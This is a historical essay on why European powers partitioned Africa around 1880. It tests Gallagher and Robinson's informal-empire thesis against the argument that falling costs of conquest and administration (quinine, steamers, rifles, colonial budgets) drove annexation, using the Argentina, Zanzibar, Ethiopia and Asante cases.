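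One weakness of the theory is that it easily fits any outcome if historians judge whether informal control worked only by whether Britain annexed the place. They need evidence other than the annexation that informal control was failing. The theory would be hard to defend if Britain had often annexed places where its influence was secure and no rival was near.

The Royal Navy could have taken Zanzibar cheaply at almost any time in the nineteenth century. For decades Britain instead worked through the sultan, whose claims on the mainland gave it influence along the coast. Gallagher and Robinson credit this largely to the British consul, John Kirk. Britain declared a protectorate only in 1890, after a new rival, Germany, had established itself on the mainland opposite. One island cannot settle the question for a continent, but the timing fits the view that failing informal control led to annexation.

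### Whether governments wanted such control at all

Some historians think Gallagher and Robinson overstated how much policy the mid-Victorian record shows. Platt (1968) argued in *The Imperialism of Free Trade: Some Reservations* that they had read back into the period a later, broader idea of government that the mid-Victorians neither anticipated nor shared. If officials of the 1850s did not think it was their job to establish British control over foreign markets, then the aim of the 1880s was new. That would contradict both the cost-lowering explanation and Gallagher and Robinson's account, which assume that the aim stayed the same.

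Platt held that Britain asked only for fair and equal treatment in Latin America. One can reply that equal treatment suited Britain well while its industry and finance were far ahead of everyone else's. Britain also got better than equal treatment in its 1810 treaty with the Portuguese court in Brazil, one of Gallagher and Robinson's examples, which set a lower tariff on British goods than on goods from Portugal itself. But the treaty is too early to show what ministers wanted in 1850, and it came soon after Britain had rescued the Portuguese royal family from Napoleon.

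Argentina has been the main test case for informal empire. In 1992 the historian Andrew Thompson looked there for three signs of it: indirect British power, an unequal division of the gains from trade, and local elites who served British interests. According to Hopkins's summary in *Informal Empire in Argentina* (1994), he largely did not find them. British influence was very limited before the 1870s, and although trade and investment then grew enormously, Britain had no monopoly and little say over policy. The Argentine elite negotiated for its own benefit, and both countries gained.

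Hopkins says that Platt's evidence settles this for the years before 1870, but he disputes the rest. He argues that the limits on British influence prove little unless one first asks what Britain wanted. Its priority in Argentina was to invest and to be repaid. The entry of American firms into the meat-packing industry in 1907 served that priority, though it looks like a British loss, because larger meat exports helped Argentina to pay its debts to London. It also does not matter that Argentine leaders acted in their own interests, because Gallagher and Robinson never required collaborators to be dupes, and unequal partners can both gain.

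This disagreement reflects different views of power. Hopkins uses the political economist Susan Strange's distinction between relational power, the ability to win a particular bargain, and structural power, the ability to decide what choices the other side has. Critics who study individual bargains find plenty of Argentine successes, but Hopkins replies that Britain had set the terms on which Argentina bargained. In 1913 Britain accounted for about 28 percent of Argentina's foreign trade, while Argentina accounted for less than 5 percent of Britain's.

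Hopkins's main example is the financial crisis of 1890, which threatened Argentina's payments on its foreign debt. Argentina and its creditors reached a settlement in 1893. Argentina resumed full interest payments in 1897, a year ahead of schedule, and returned to the gold standard in 1899. It also sold parts of its state railways, mostly to British companies, to raise money. Hopkins attributes this obedience to the lack of any other lender. Argentina had sought a loan from the United States in 1892 and failed to get one.

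Hopkins makes a strong case that Argentina depended on London. He is less convincing about what the British government wanted, because the Argentine example is mostly about creditors and he treats the City of London's interests as Britain's. He thinks the term "informal imperialism" fits Argentina, since it describes a process that eroded the country's sovereignty, but he leaves open whether the erosion was complete enough to call the result an empire.

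Hopkins's findings still bear on the timing of annexation in Africa. Gallagher and Robinson believed that informal control worked best in the middle of the century and that foreign competition later pushed Britain into annexation. Hopkins finds that British influence in Argentina grew in those later decades. Informal control was therefore not failing everywhere in the 1880s, and anyone who explains annexation by that failure has to show that it was failing in the African territories Britain annexed. Argentina does not help to separate the two triggers, though, because Britain had little reason to conquer a country that paid its debts, and conquest would also have been expensive. A British expedition had seized Buenos Aires in 1806 and soon lost it.

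Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "informal empire." Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, traces it to Charles Ryle Fay, an economic historian who used it in lectures at Oxford in 1933. Britain had recently given up free trade and was choosing between closer ties with its colonies and its old trade with countries such as Argentina. Fay called these countries an informal empire, meaning a commercial sphere that British industry had built without political control. Gallagher and Robinson adopted the phrase and gave it a political meaning, in which the British state promoted trade partly to extend its power.

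Evidence that Britain had an informal empire in Fay's sense therefore need not show that any minister wanted control. The historian Martin Lynn thought the difficulty for West Africa was more conceptual than empirical, because it was unclear whether British influence there amounted to imperialism in any real sense. Gallagher himself later preferred the term British "world system".

Some Victorians understood the idea without using the phrase. Attard quotes the Liberal politician Edward Buller, who told Parliament in 1846 that under free trade foreign nations would become valuable colonies "without imposing on us the responsibility of governing them." Attard thinks Buller may have been unusually blunt. His speech shows that the idea existed by 1846, but one speech isn't enough to show that it guided policy.

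The historian John Darwin's reading fits the cost-lowering explanation better. He argued in 1997 that where Britain relied on informal methods, Victorian governments had as much influence as their limited power allowed, but less than they wanted. If so, more power would have led them to exert more control. But governments that wanted more obedient trading partners did not necessarily want to rule them. Britain held back for a long time in Zanzibar, where its power was hardly limited at all, which suggests that its governments often did not want to rule.

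### France, Germany and King Leopold

Britain was only one of the powers, and it often reacted to the others. If French or German aims changed, that change helped to cause the partition, even if British aims were constant.

French governors of Senegal had wanted to advance towards the Niger since the 1850s, but Paris had mostly been unwilling to pay for it. That changed in 1879, when new republican ministers took office. Charles de Freycinet, the minister of public works and soon afterwards prime minister, supported a railway from Senegal towards the Niger. Admiral Jean Jauréguiberry, the navy minister, who had governed Senegal in the early 1860s, backed the military advance that went with it.

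Jauréguiberry's career shows that whether French aims were constant depends on whose aims are meant. He and the officers in Senegal may well have wanted the same thing for twenty years, but in 1879 men who shared their view gained control of the budget. Hoping for a rich market in the interior, they asked parliament for much more money than their predecessors had been willing to spend. One would not expect this of a government that had merely been waiting for conquest to become cheaper. The new policy was also insecure. Jules Ferry, the prime minister most closely associated with colonial expansion, lost office in March 1885 after a military setback in Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam. That December the Chamber of Deputies approved the money to stay there by only four votes.

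The evidence for a constant aim is weaker still in Germany. When Bismarck made peace with France in 1871, he took Alsace and part of Lorraine and showed no interest in French colonies. He kept resisting colonial schemes into the 1880s, but between April and July 1884 he placed South West Africa, Togo and Cameroon under German protection. Historians have suggested that he wanted to win votes in that autumn's elections, to protect merchants who feared exclusion by Britain and France, or to pick a useful quarrel with Britain. These motives all concern what colonies were worth to him at the time. It is hard to think of any fall in the cost of conquest between 1881 and 1884 that would explain his decision.

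Cost did matter to Bismarck in another way, since he might not have claimed the territories without hoping that chartered companies would administer them. When the companies struggled, his interest faded. By 1888 he was telling a colonial enthusiast that his map of Africa lay in Europe, where Germany sat between Russia and France. He therefore seems to have been sensitive to the cost of administration, or at least to what he expected it to be. But his interest in colonies appeared in 1884 and had largely gone by 1888, so it was not a long-held aim.

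Leopold II fits the idea of a latent motive much better. Before he became king in 1865 he was already urging Belgium to acquire a colony, and he later tried to obtain the Philippines from Spain. One would expect such lesser efforts if the wish was real. He wanted a profitable colony almost anywhere, and he turned to central Africa when an opening appeared there. In 1877 the explorer Henry Morton Stanley reached the mouth of the Congo after crossing the continent, and Leopold soon hired him. Leopold learned from Stanley's journey how one might get into the interior, and it encouraged him to think the region worth having. The journey therefore changed both the cost and the reward he expected.

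King Leopold consistently wanted a colony, but the Belgian government and parliament had almost no interest in one. The Belgian state took over the Congo only in 1908, after an international outcry over the atrocities committed under his rule.

Some Britons also had long-standing ambitions. *Victorian origins* describes how British groups abroad used men and money from home to trade, settle land and raise revenue, while seeking support from the press and a friendly lobby in London. It calls their footholds "bridgeheads" and names Cecil Rhodes as the supreme practitioner of this kind of politics after 1880. Such people may have wanted African territory long before they got it, but they still had to persuade a government to annex it.

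### What a refusal can prove

Gallagher and Robinson warn that "refusals to annex are no proof of reluctance to control." They quote Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, who wrote in 1845 that Britain would not be indifferent if another power set up a protectorate over Pacific islands where Britain had declined to do so. His statement shows that he wanted to keep rivals out. Most refusals come without such evidence, and a refusal alone does not prove a hidden wish for control either.

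As with the petitions from traders and missionaries, a minister's refusal on grounds of cost doesn't show whether he wanted the territory. To find out, a historian needs to know what he would have done if it had cost less. The best evidence would be a private note naming an acceptable price, or his response to an offer of a similar territory for almost nothing. The Foreign Office's willingness to leave West Africa to others in 1884 comes close to the second kind, but accepting the territory also meant risking trouble with rival powers.

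How far a document can be trusted also depends on its intended readers. Salisbury made his remark about Nyasaland in Parliament, to people who wanted him to spend money, so he had good reason to exaggerate the sacrifice and play down the gain. The Foreign Office paper of 1884 was confidential, so officials had less need to exaggerate, although they also write to persuade colleagues and to protect themselves if a policy goes wrong. Stated reasons for annexation need the same caution. A minister who simply wanted a territory could say that a foreign threat had forced him to annex it, and Parliament would probably accept that more readily than ambition. The reluctance that Gallagher and Robinson find so often in the record may therefore partly reflect how ministers and officials chose to present their aims.

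Officials' later actions can be more informative than what they wrote, but even these may not settle the question. A year after Salisbury refused to help in Nyasaland, a British official declared a protectorate over part of it, and by 1891 Britain had claimed the whole. In between, a Portuguese expedition had advanced towards the area, threatening British influence there, and Rhodes had offered money towards the expense of taking and running it. Informal control was failing in the same few months that formal rule was becoming cheaper for the Treasury, so either could explain Salisbury's change of mind.

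## Whether the costs of conquest and government fell

Cecil Rhodes's offer to pay made Nyasaland cheaper for the Treasury without any change in weapons or medicine. Most people who say that empire became cheaper mean that technology made it cheaper, and they usually rely on the historian Daniel Headrick. He made the argument in a 1979 article and in *The Tools of Empire* (1981), and revisited it in *Power over Peoples* (2010).

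Headrick complained that historians had studied the motives of missionaries, merchants, soldiers and politicians at length but had taken their means for granted. Some mentioned only "a power advantage", and others thought the matter too trivial to mention. His example was D. K. Fieldhouse, who wondered why the critical period of imperialism fell in the thirty years after 1880 but did not examine the means that Europeans had acquired by then.

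In Headrick's account, by the early nineteenth century Europeans had nearly reached the limit of what they could conquer. Britain lost a war in Afghanistan, France conquered Algeria at great expense, and many attempts to enter sub-Saharan Africa failed. Industry then supplied steamboats, quinine and better guns, and the guns in particular made expansion "cheap, easy, and rapid".

This would explain why Europeans could conquer Africa in 1890 when they could not in 1820. But these technologies arrived over about sixty years, so one has to check whether each came at the right time to explain the annexations. Headrick's claim also covers both money spent and lives lost, which did not always fall together.

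### Death rates

*The White Man's Grave* (Curtin 1961) estimates that in the later eighteenth century between 300 and 700 of every thousand Europeans who arrived on the West African coast died within a year. After the first year, the death rate was perhaps 80 to 120 per thousand. Malaria was the main killer, followed by yellow fever, and in the early nineteenth century doctors made things worse. At the start of a fever they commonly drew 20 to 50 of the body's about 180 ounces of blood, and they gave large doses of calomel, a mercury compound that dehydrated patients further.

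Treatment improved in the 1840s. Doctors on the coast gave up heavy bleeding, used less mercury, and began giving quinine to healthy people to prevent malaria. Quinine, which comes from cinchona bark, had been cheap enough for general use since the early 1830s, but surgeons who used it as a preventive gave doses that were too small and too irregular. T. R. H. Thomson, a naval surgeon on the Niger expedition of 1841–42, found that full protection required six to ten grains a day. He had no fever in Africa, but he stopped taking the drug when he returned to England and came down with malaria there. At the end of 1848 the army's medical department advised the West African governors to adopt preventive quinine.

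Three steamer expeditions up the Niger suggest how much difference quinine made. The first, in 1832–34, lost 83 percent of its Europeans, and the expedition of 1841–42 lost 35 percent. In 1854 a naval doctor named Baikie, whose medical orders included quinine, went farther up the river system than any European before him and lost nobody. Curtin's figures for larger groups show a smaller fall in death rates.

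| Europeans in West Africa | Years | Deaths per thousand each year |
|---|---|---|
| Enlisted soldiers | 1819–36 | 483 |
| Army officers | 1819–36 | 209 |
| Royal Navy's African squadron | 1825–45 | 65 |
| Royal Navy's African squadron | 1858–67 | 27 |
| Officials, Gold Coast | 1881–97 | 76 |
| Officials, Lagos | 1881–97 | 53 |

Comparing the officials of the 1880s with the enlisted soldiers of the 1820s would exaggerate the improvement, because officials probably lived more like officers. The officials' death rate was 64 to 75 percent lower than that of the earlier officers. Curtin claims only that the reforms cut deaths on shore by at least half.

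It is also hard to say how much of this was due to quinine. *Monthly Summary*, a medical digest of the period, reports only seven fever deaths in 1856 among 1,680 men of the African squadron, all of whom took quinine daily. But the squadron's death rate from all causes had already fallen to 27 per thousand by 1846–48, when the navy was only beginning to use quinine regularly. Other precautions, such as anchoring a mile offshore and limiting trips ashore, probably account for much of the decline.

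Whatever the cause, the death rate for Europeans living on the coast fell some forty years before the partition. The fall may have influenced British policy at the time. Curtin connects it with the capture of Lagos in 1851, the founding of a colony there ten years later, and the new interest in the Niger as a route inland. He calls the medical reforms a "permissive factor" in the later scramble, which seems right. Without them, far more Europeans would have died in the partition of West Africa, but something else must explain why the partition began around 1880.

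The figures above cover Europeans who lived in Africa or patrolled its coast, not soldiers on campaign. According to the summary of Curtin's later book, *Disease and empire* (1998), the death rate from disease among European soldiers fell by nearly 90 percent between about 1815 and 1914, but mainly in barracks. On campaign, especially in the tropics, soldiers still died at rates as high as ever.

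*Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)* gives death rates from disease for French and British troops. When France invaded Madagascar in 1895, disease killed about 300 of every thousand men. Among troops in barracks there, the rate soon dropped to about 30, and by 1913 it was 5. The rate showed no steady trend across British campaigns. The force that tried to relieve Khartoum in 1885 lost men to disease at twice the rate of the 1874 march on Kumasi, the Asante capital. The 1896 campaign in Mashonaland had the lowest rate of any major British overseas deployment up to that time. Officers on the Kumasi march had orders to give out quinine and to boil and filter the water, and most later expeditions followed such rules less well.

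Before the partition began, medicine had made tropical colonies much safer to administer by reducing deaths in barracks. It had done little to reduce deaths on campaign, so conquest was not much safer. Many summaries of Headrick's argument miss this difference because they treat quinine as a tool of conquest.

Cohen (1983), in *Malaria and French Imperialism*, makes the strongest objection to the medical part of the argument. The French used surprisingly little quinine, even into the twentieth century, and they kept dying of malaria while their empire steadily grew. In the colonies for which Cohen gives figures, the death rate fell after the conquest. It fell from 61 per thousand in 1881, the year of the French invasion, to 12 in 1892 in Tunisia, and from 115 in 1861 to 29 in 1892 in Cochinchina, in southern Vietnam. Cohen attributes the improvement to better communications and living conditions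 in territories that France had already subdued. Curtin (1998) reached much the same view, writing that tropical medicine gained far more from the conquest of Africa than it contributed to it.

Cohen also points out that the French replaced European soldiers with Africans. In the western Sudan, the French lost 280 Europeans per thousand. At that rate, a column of 1,000 Europeans would lose 280 men, while a column of 100 Europeans and 900 Africans would lose 28 Europeans, nine-tenths fewer, without any improvement in medicine. African soldiers died too, though probably less often from malaria and with less effect on opinion in Paris.

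### Steamers, guns and cables

Steamers were on the Niger by 1832, nearly fifty years before the partition. They could travel against the current and enter water too shallow for sailing ships. A regular steamship line linked Britain with West Africa from 1852. On the Congo, rapids near the coast kept steamers out until the early 1880s, when Leopold's agents carried steamers past the rapids in pieces. So the cost of river transport fell well before the annexations on the Niger, but at the same time as those on the Congo.

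Steamers also lowered the cost of informal control. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of Headrick's 1979 article, credits the river steamboat with much of Britain's success in the Opium War of the 1840s, and cites Commodore Perry's visit to Japan in the 1850s as another display of Western technology. Britain and the United States used their ships to open ports in China and Japan without annexing either country, though Britain did seize Hong Kong. Gunboats made it easier to threaten a river kingdom as well as to conquer one, so their arrival need not have made a government more likely to choose formal rule.

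Until the 1830s, British soldiers carried a musket much like the one used at Blenheim in 1704. Rifling, percussion caps and better bullets then made muzzle-loaders far more accurate and reliable. Breech-loading rifles came next, and soldiers could reload them quickly and while lying down. Prussia had them in the 1840s, and Britain and France adopted them in 1866. Hiram Maxim built his machine gun in 1884, and European armies adopted it over the following years.

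Breech-loaders therefore came some ten or fifteen years before the rush inland. They fit the timing better than any other technology Headrick discusses, since officers needed a few years to get the rifles to Africa and learn what they could do there. The Maxim gun came too late to explain the German claims of 1884. It could only have helped with the later conquest of the interior, much of which happened years after the powers had claimed the land on paper.

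A new rifle could lower the cost of conquest even if it cost more than the old one, because a smaller force could win with it. The cost of conquest depended on the difference between the two sides' weapons, which is closer to θ in the Roman model than to the price of a gun. In the South African War of 1899–1902, for example, the Boer republics never had more than 50,000 men in the field, but they had modern rifles, and Britain had to send more than half a million men to subdue them.

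To preserve Europeans' advantage in weapons, the powers agreed at Brussels in 1890 to restrict sales of modern firearms across much of tropical Africa. Menelik still bought large numbers of them for Ethiopia, which helped it defeat Italy at Adwa. Conquest was therefore cheap partly because of a trade policy that the powers adopted after the partition had begun.

Telegraph cables reached Zanzibar and South Africa in 1879, but most British posts on the West African coast had none until 1885 or 1886. So when Bismarck claimed Togo and Cameroon in 1884, the telegraph had not yet made that coast easier to govern. Cables could also hinder conquest, because a minister could use them to stop an officer who would otherwise have had months to act alone. But the officers who started wars were often far inland, where telegraph lines were usually built after the army arrived.

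Ocean freight rates fell through much of the later nineteenth century, and after 1869 the Suez Canal shortened the voyage from Europe to East Africa. But shipping costs did not drop sharply around the start of the partition. Cheaper shipping reduced the cost of both supplying a garrison and trading with an independent ruler, so on its own it was no reason to prefer annexation.

### African soldiers and African wars

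The cost of conquest depended not only on guns and ships but also on how many Africans would fight for the Europeans and how much the Europeans' opponents were fighting one another, so it can't be measured just by listing each side's equipment.

According to Cohen, the French recruited soldiers in the territories they had just conquered and used those soldiers to conquer the next. Each annexation therefore lowered the cost of the one after it. This is a problem for the cost-lowering explanation, in which cost falls first and annexation follows. If France made its first advances for some other reason, such as the change of ministers in 1879, those advances could have made later ones cheaper. A historian who compared costs in 1875 and 1895 would find a large fall and might take it for the cause of the whole process.

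Reid argues in *Africa's Revolutionary Nineteenth Century and the Idea of the 'Scramble'* that Africans were already changing the continent's politics before Europeans intervened, and that European power in Africa depended on those changes. Kings, rebels and warlords had built more professional armies, usually with imported guns, and were using these armies to expand or to hold their states together. When Europeans arrived, they joined these struggles. Buganda, a kingdom in what is now Uganda, fought alongside the British against its neighbour Bunyoro and took on what Reid calls a "sub-imperial" role. Reid insists that none of this reduces European responsibility for the violence.

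Headrick argues that superior technology let small forces defeat large African armies. Reid classes this argument with the histories of empire that pay less attention to Africa itself. The criticism has some force, because the same rifles would have helped the British less if they had fought Bunyoro without allies. A ruler with a better reason to stay neutral could have made conquest considerably harder.

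Divisions among Africans also make it harder to separate the two main explanations of annexation. Reid describes A. G. Hopkins's account of the Yoruba wars in what is now south-western Nigeria, the last of which ran from 1877 to 1893. As exports shifted from slaves to palm oil, Yoruba rulers lost wealth and authority and went to war to recover them. The fighting disrupted trade and drew Britain into annexing the region in the 1890s. Years of fighting each other probably also made the Yoruba states easier to conquer. Because the same wars made informal control less valuable, we cannot tell from Britain's annexation of a divided region which change mattered more.

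Headrick's later book is more cautious than his first. He warns against turning a conclusion about one period into "a law of history", and looks at cases that technology does not explain. He thinks Britain conquered India more through tactics and organisation than through weapons, and that disease kept Portugal from repeating in Africa what Spain had done in the Americas. After 1945, armies with complete control of the air lost to insurgents on the ground. Headrick concludes that power over nature does not necessarily bring power over people.

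The reviewer for Connections describes Headrick's book as "apparently undermining his own thesis", but also calls it complementary to his earlier one. In the reviewer's reading, a lead in weapons brings diminishing returns, and opponents can often copy the weapons. Adopting a new gun could even make an army weaker. Zulu regiments, for example, were effective with thrusting spears, but fighters liked firearms because they no longer had to fight at close quarters.

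The reviewer also says that Headrick understates how much local people did to maintain European empires in India and the Americas, and that his map of African empires is wrong in almost every detail. The map errors do little to weaken an argument about rifles, but understating local help is more serious, because the same mistake about Africa would lead one to credit technology with savings that African soldiers and allies made possible.

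### The cost of governing

Frederick Lugard's forces conquered most of Northern Nigeria between 1900 and 1903, and the budgets that followed are a good test of whether ruling African territory had become cheap. Published spending for 1900–1 was only £62,579. Alfred Lyttelton, the colonial secretary, later told Parliament that this left out £145,400 for the West African Frontier Force, the African regiments under British officers that did the fighting. The published figure therefore omitted 70 percent of the real cost. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lyttelton expected spending for 1903–4 to reach £382,889, including £167,591 for the force.

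Lyttelton described the local revenue as "still very small". He hoped that it would grow and allow a smaller grant from London, but he refused to promise this. In 1906, several years after the conquest, the protectorate's authorised spending was £500,000, of which the Treasury was to supply £315,000, or 63 percent, as Winston Churchill told the Commons (Hansard, 1906). The grant later fell to £246,000, but in 1911 the government raised it to £365,000. Hansard (1911) attributes the increase largely to a new railway to Kano and the interest on its loan, and also to tin mining, police, posts and telegraphs. Some of that spending might pay for itself later, but a minister who had approved the conquest because administration had become cheap would have hoped to spend less.

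Southern Nigeria was much better off because it had the ports. It raised roughly £1 million in 1906, mostly from customs duties, and helped to subsidise the north. A government can collect customs with a few clerks at a harbour, while taxing farmers inland takes collectors, a count of the population and usually some soldiers.

Britain and France wanted their colonies to pay for themselves. Frankema and van Waijenburg explain in *From Coast to Hinterland* that neither government was willing to spend much domestic tax revenue on its growing empire in West Africa, so colonial governments had to raise their own money as quickly as possible. The older coastal settlements already had small tax systems, which expanded as the conquest went on. Adding territory to a working colony with a customs house would have been cheaper than founding a new colony. This advantage existed before the partition,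 at least in places such as Lagos and Senegal, but it could not help Germany, which had no colonies in Africa before 1884.

Inland, colonial governments turned to hut taxes (a fixed charge on each dwelling) and poll taxes (a fixed charge on each adult). They introduced these taxes mostly during or after the conquest, and collecting them could be costly. In Sierra Leone, a new hut tax set off a revolt in 1898, and Britain had to pay for the campaign that suppressed it.

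For a time, chartered companies shifted the cost of administration from the government to shareholders, who paid in the hope of later profits. A minister could then claim a territory without asking parliament for money. But the savings often did not last. The Imperial British East Africa Company ran short of money and gave up its territory in 1895. When Britain took over the Royal Niger Company's lands at the start of 1900, it paid the company £865,000 in compensation, more than twice Northern Nigeria's expected spending for 1903–4. Rhodes's British South Africa Company governed the Rhodesias into the 1920s but paid no dividend during that time, so its shareholders in effect subsidised the empire.

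Another way to save money was indirect rule, which meant leaving African rulers in office and governing through them. Lugard did this in Northern Nigeria, where the emirs already had courts and tax collectors, so a few British officials could supervise a large population and take a share of the revenue. Where such institutions did not exist, as among the Igbo, the British later tried to create chiefs, with much less success.

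The institutions that made indirect rule cheap would also have made informal control easier. A ruler who can collect taxes for a British official can usually keep a road open for a British merchant. By this reasoning, Britain often had the least need for formal rule in the places where it was cheapest. In such a place, cheap administration explains annexation only if local institutions reduced the cost of formal rule by more than they improved the best peaceful alternative, or if a rival threatened to take the place first.

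Neither method was new in 1880. Britain had ruled much of India through a chartered company until 1858, and it still governed large parts of the country through Indian princes. Officials who wanted a cheap African empire in 1850 could have copied either arrangement. They mostly did not, which suggests that they were waiting for something other than a cheaper way to govern.

Low spending can also mean that a government is doing very little. *Colonial Taxation and Government Spending in British Africa, 1880-1940* (Frankema 2010) contrasts two views of the colonial state. In one, near-absolutist governments extracted as much revenue as they could to strengthen their hold on African societies. In the other, European powers built "states without substance" and ran them with minimal resources. If the second view is right, a small colonial budget does not show that governing had become cheaper,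 because governments may have provided few schools and roads and left large areas that officials rarely visited.

That saved the Treasury money, and it could have influenced a minister's decision. But the saving came about because governments changed what they would accept as formal rule. Article 35 of the Berlin Act, which set modest requirements, may have encouraged this change on the coasts.

### What officials knew about the costs

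Figures like these can show when a cost fell and by how much, and they can rule out some causes. The Maxim gun did not lead to the claims of 1884, for example, and Northern Nigeria's taxes did not pay for its conquest. But the figures cannot show whether anyone in London, Paris or Berlin knew costs had fallen, or annexed territory for that reason.

There is good evidence that ministers noticed when European death rates were high. Three governors of Sierra Leone died in successive years between 1826 and 1828, and in 1830 the British government announced that it would withdraw as many Europeans from the colony as possible, mainly for medical reasons. After the deaths on the Niger in 1841, Robert Peel's new government ordered the expedition to leave. Curtin suspects that the death rate was partly an excuse, since Peel's ministers were less keen on humanitarian projects than their predecessors,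 but it could work as an excuse only if other people found it a convincing reason to leave.

It is much harder to show that ministers noticed the improvement. Curtin finds more optimism among missionaries and some officials from the late 1840s, but West Africa kept its deadly reputation long after the death rate had fallen. Even Baikie at first gave more credit to the season of his voyage than to quinine. By the 1880s and 1890s, according to Curtin's later book, the public and politicians took little interest in deaths from disease, and when they did, they looked at the number of deaths rather than the death rate. In 1885, William Gladstone's government suffered far more politically from its army's failure to rescue General Gordon at Khartoum than from the number of soldiers who died of disease on the way.

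This indifference seems to have arisen because governments had come to care more about what they might win or lose in Africa, and were willing to accept deaths that had alarmed their predecessors. It could also be read as support for the cost-lowering explanation, since people may stop discussing a problem once it no longer stands in their way, but soldiers on campaign were still dying at the old rates.

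## Campaigns that ended in annexation and campaigns that did not

If falling costs led to annexation, governments should have kept the places they conquered cheaply and stayed out of places that were expensive to conquer. Nine campaigns between 1868 and 1903 provide a rough test. Eight of them were British, and British armies went into both Asante and the Sudan more than once, so we can look at what changed between those campaigns.

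### Ethiopia in 1868 and 1896

In 1862 Emperor Tewodros II of Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) asked Britain for an alliance and modern weapons. The Foreign Office did not reply, and Tewodros took a group of Europeans hostage, including the British consul. When gifts and negotiation failed to free them, Britain sent 13,000 soldiers from India under Sir Robert Napier. The National Army Museum's *Abyssinia Expedition* describes how the soldiers built a harbour and twenty miles of railway on the Red Sea coast, then marched 400 miles through mountains to the emperor's fortress at Magdala. The one real battle lasted ninety minutes and killed more than 500 Abyssinians. Napier lost two men in the fighting, though several hundred others, mostly Indians, died during the expedition. Tewodros released the hostages, then shot himself as the British stormed the fortress in April 1868. Napier and his army had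 left by the middle of June.

Few of Napier's soldiers died in battle, but the campaign was very expensive. By March 1869 the government had paid £8,763,000. In a rough breakdown recorded in Hansard, Robert Lowe, the chancellor of the exchequer, attributed about half of the spending to sea transport. Shipping, coal, pack animals and land transport together made up 88 percent, and extra pay for the soldiers less than 4 percent. In the terms of the Roman model, both θ and f were very high. Napier's soldiers could beat any army they were likely to meet, but most of the money went on getting them there, so better rifles would have saved almost nothing.

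Ministers had not expected to pay so much. In April 1868 they still put the total at £5 million, assuming the army would leave by the end of May. An official estimate quoted in Hansard added £600,000 for every month it stayed after that. This gave the government a financial reason to bring the army home, but it had decided to do so before the army sailed. Benjamin Disraeli, then chancellor, said in Hansard's *The Abyssinian Expedition* that Britain was going to war "not to obtain territory, not to secure commercial advantages". He was asking for money, so he had reason to make the war sound noble, and EBSCO's account credits him with other objectives, such as sending a message to France. None of these required Britain to rule Abyssinia. Disraeli's successor as chancellor, George Ward Hunt, later in effect argued for informal control. He hoped the expedition would save Britain from small wars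 elsewhere, because it had proved that a British army could reach distant rulers.

Napier's promise to leave also made the campaign easier. He announced that Britain did not intend to occupy any part of the country, and Tewodros's rivals let the British cross their land. Some of them received weapons afterwards. They would probably have helped less if the British had planned to stay.

Italy did intend to stay in Ethiopia, and claimed a protectorate over it under an 1889 treaty. But the treaty's Amharic and Italian texts differed, and Emperor Menelik rejected the claim. On 1 March 1896 an Italian army of about 17,700 men, many of them Eritreans, attacked perhaps 100,000 Ethiopians near Adwa. About 6,000 of the Italian force died. The prime minister, Francesco Crispi, lost office, and his successor needed about 140 million lire (some £5.5 million) to pay for the war. In October Italy recognised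 Ethiopia's independence but kept its colony in Eritrea.

European weapons improved a good deal between 1868 and 1896, yet Ethiopia was far harder for a European army to beat in 1896. Menelik had bought modern rifles, and most of the regional rulers fought on his side. How hard a country was to conquer therefore depended partly on what the invader wanted, a factor that tends to be missing from the cost-lowering explanation. An easy expedition to punish a ruler is poor evidence that annexing his country would also have been easy.

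Italy's defeat does fit the explanation in another way. Crispi wanted the territory, but taking it proved too difficult. Italy returned with aircraft and poison gas in 1935 and conquered the country, much as one would expect if it had still wanted the territory forty years later. But by then Italy had a Fascist government with ambitions of its own, which could also explain the invasion.

### Asante in 1874

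Asante was a confederation of states inland from the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana. In 1873 its army invaded the British-protected part of the coast. Sir Garnet Wolseley led about 2,500 British soldiers inland, along with West Indian and African troops, and took the capital, Kumasi, on 4 February 1874. He burned it and returned to the coast. About seventy British soldiers died in the war, most of them from disease. The government had announced that it would ask Parliament for £900,000, but according to Hansard it lowered this to £800,000.

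The war cost about twenty times the Gold Coast's annual revenue, which one speaker in a debate recorded in Hansard put at £40,000 in 1872. But exports had risen from £53,000 in 1863 to £385,000 in 1872, and the speaker argued that the most important trade, with Asante, had not yet been opened. So people in London could already see a possible reward inland.

Nearly eight weeks after Kumasi fell, Lord Carnarvon, the new colonial secretary, told the Lords that it was still too early to state a policy for the Gold Coast (Hansard). In July Britain made the coast a colony, since it already had forts, merchants and customs revenue there. It left out Asante, whose capital, Kumasi, it had captured and then given up. If cheap victory were enough to bring annexation, we would expect at least a serious proposal to keep Kumasi. Admittedly, the campaign was not cheap, at £800,000, and the rainy season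 was close.

Britain got a treaty instead of territory. Reade's *Precis of the Ashanti Expedition*, a confidential history that the War Office printed in 1897, lists its terms. Asante would pay 50,000 ounces of gold, give up its claims over several neighbouring peoples, allow free trade with the coast, and keep open a road fifteen feet wide from Kumasi to the river Prah. The king also promised to do his best to check human sacrifice. These terms amount to informal control, and the army that imposed them then withdrew.

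### What had changed by 1896

Asante paid a first instalment of 1,040 ounces, about 2 percent of the indemnity. The defeat had damaged the king's authority, and the confederation began to break up. Two member states, Bekwai and Kokofu, revolted. After a civil war in 1875, most of the people of a third, Juaben, fled into British territory. King Kwaku Dua II died in 1884, a year after he took office, and nobody replaced him for several years. In 1885 three more provinces declared independence.

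In 1887 the British government sent an officer to help the Asante states agree on a new king, even though conquest would have been cheap at the time. Asante had no central government that could organise a defence, and Wolseley had already led a British force to Kumasi. Prempeh took office in March 1888 with a British representative present, and the governor of the Gold Coast, Sir Brandford Griffith, recommended friendship and no undue interference. Britain was trying to rebuild the state it had weakened, because informal control depended on a ruler who could keep the roads open.

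Germany had claimed Togo, to the east of the Gold Coast, in 1884, and France was active to the west. Reade blames the loss of trade from Gold Coast ports partly on German and French competition and partly on disorder in Asante. But the rival powers had been there for about ten years before Britain occupied Kumasi, and Britain first responded to the lost trade by supporting a king. The foreign threat may have made ministers less patient without determining what they did.

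The later quarrel arose because Prempeh's government was recovering. In 1892 it regained authority over Nkoranza, to the north, whose market at Kintampo received caravans from the interior. The next year its troops moved towards Atebubu, which was under British protection. They withdrew when Britain sent an ultimatum and a constabulary force, but had already destroyed Kintampo. British officials, who had complained of Asante's disorder in the 1880s, now complained of its power. They wanted a king strong enough to protect trade but too weak to control it, which may have been impossible.

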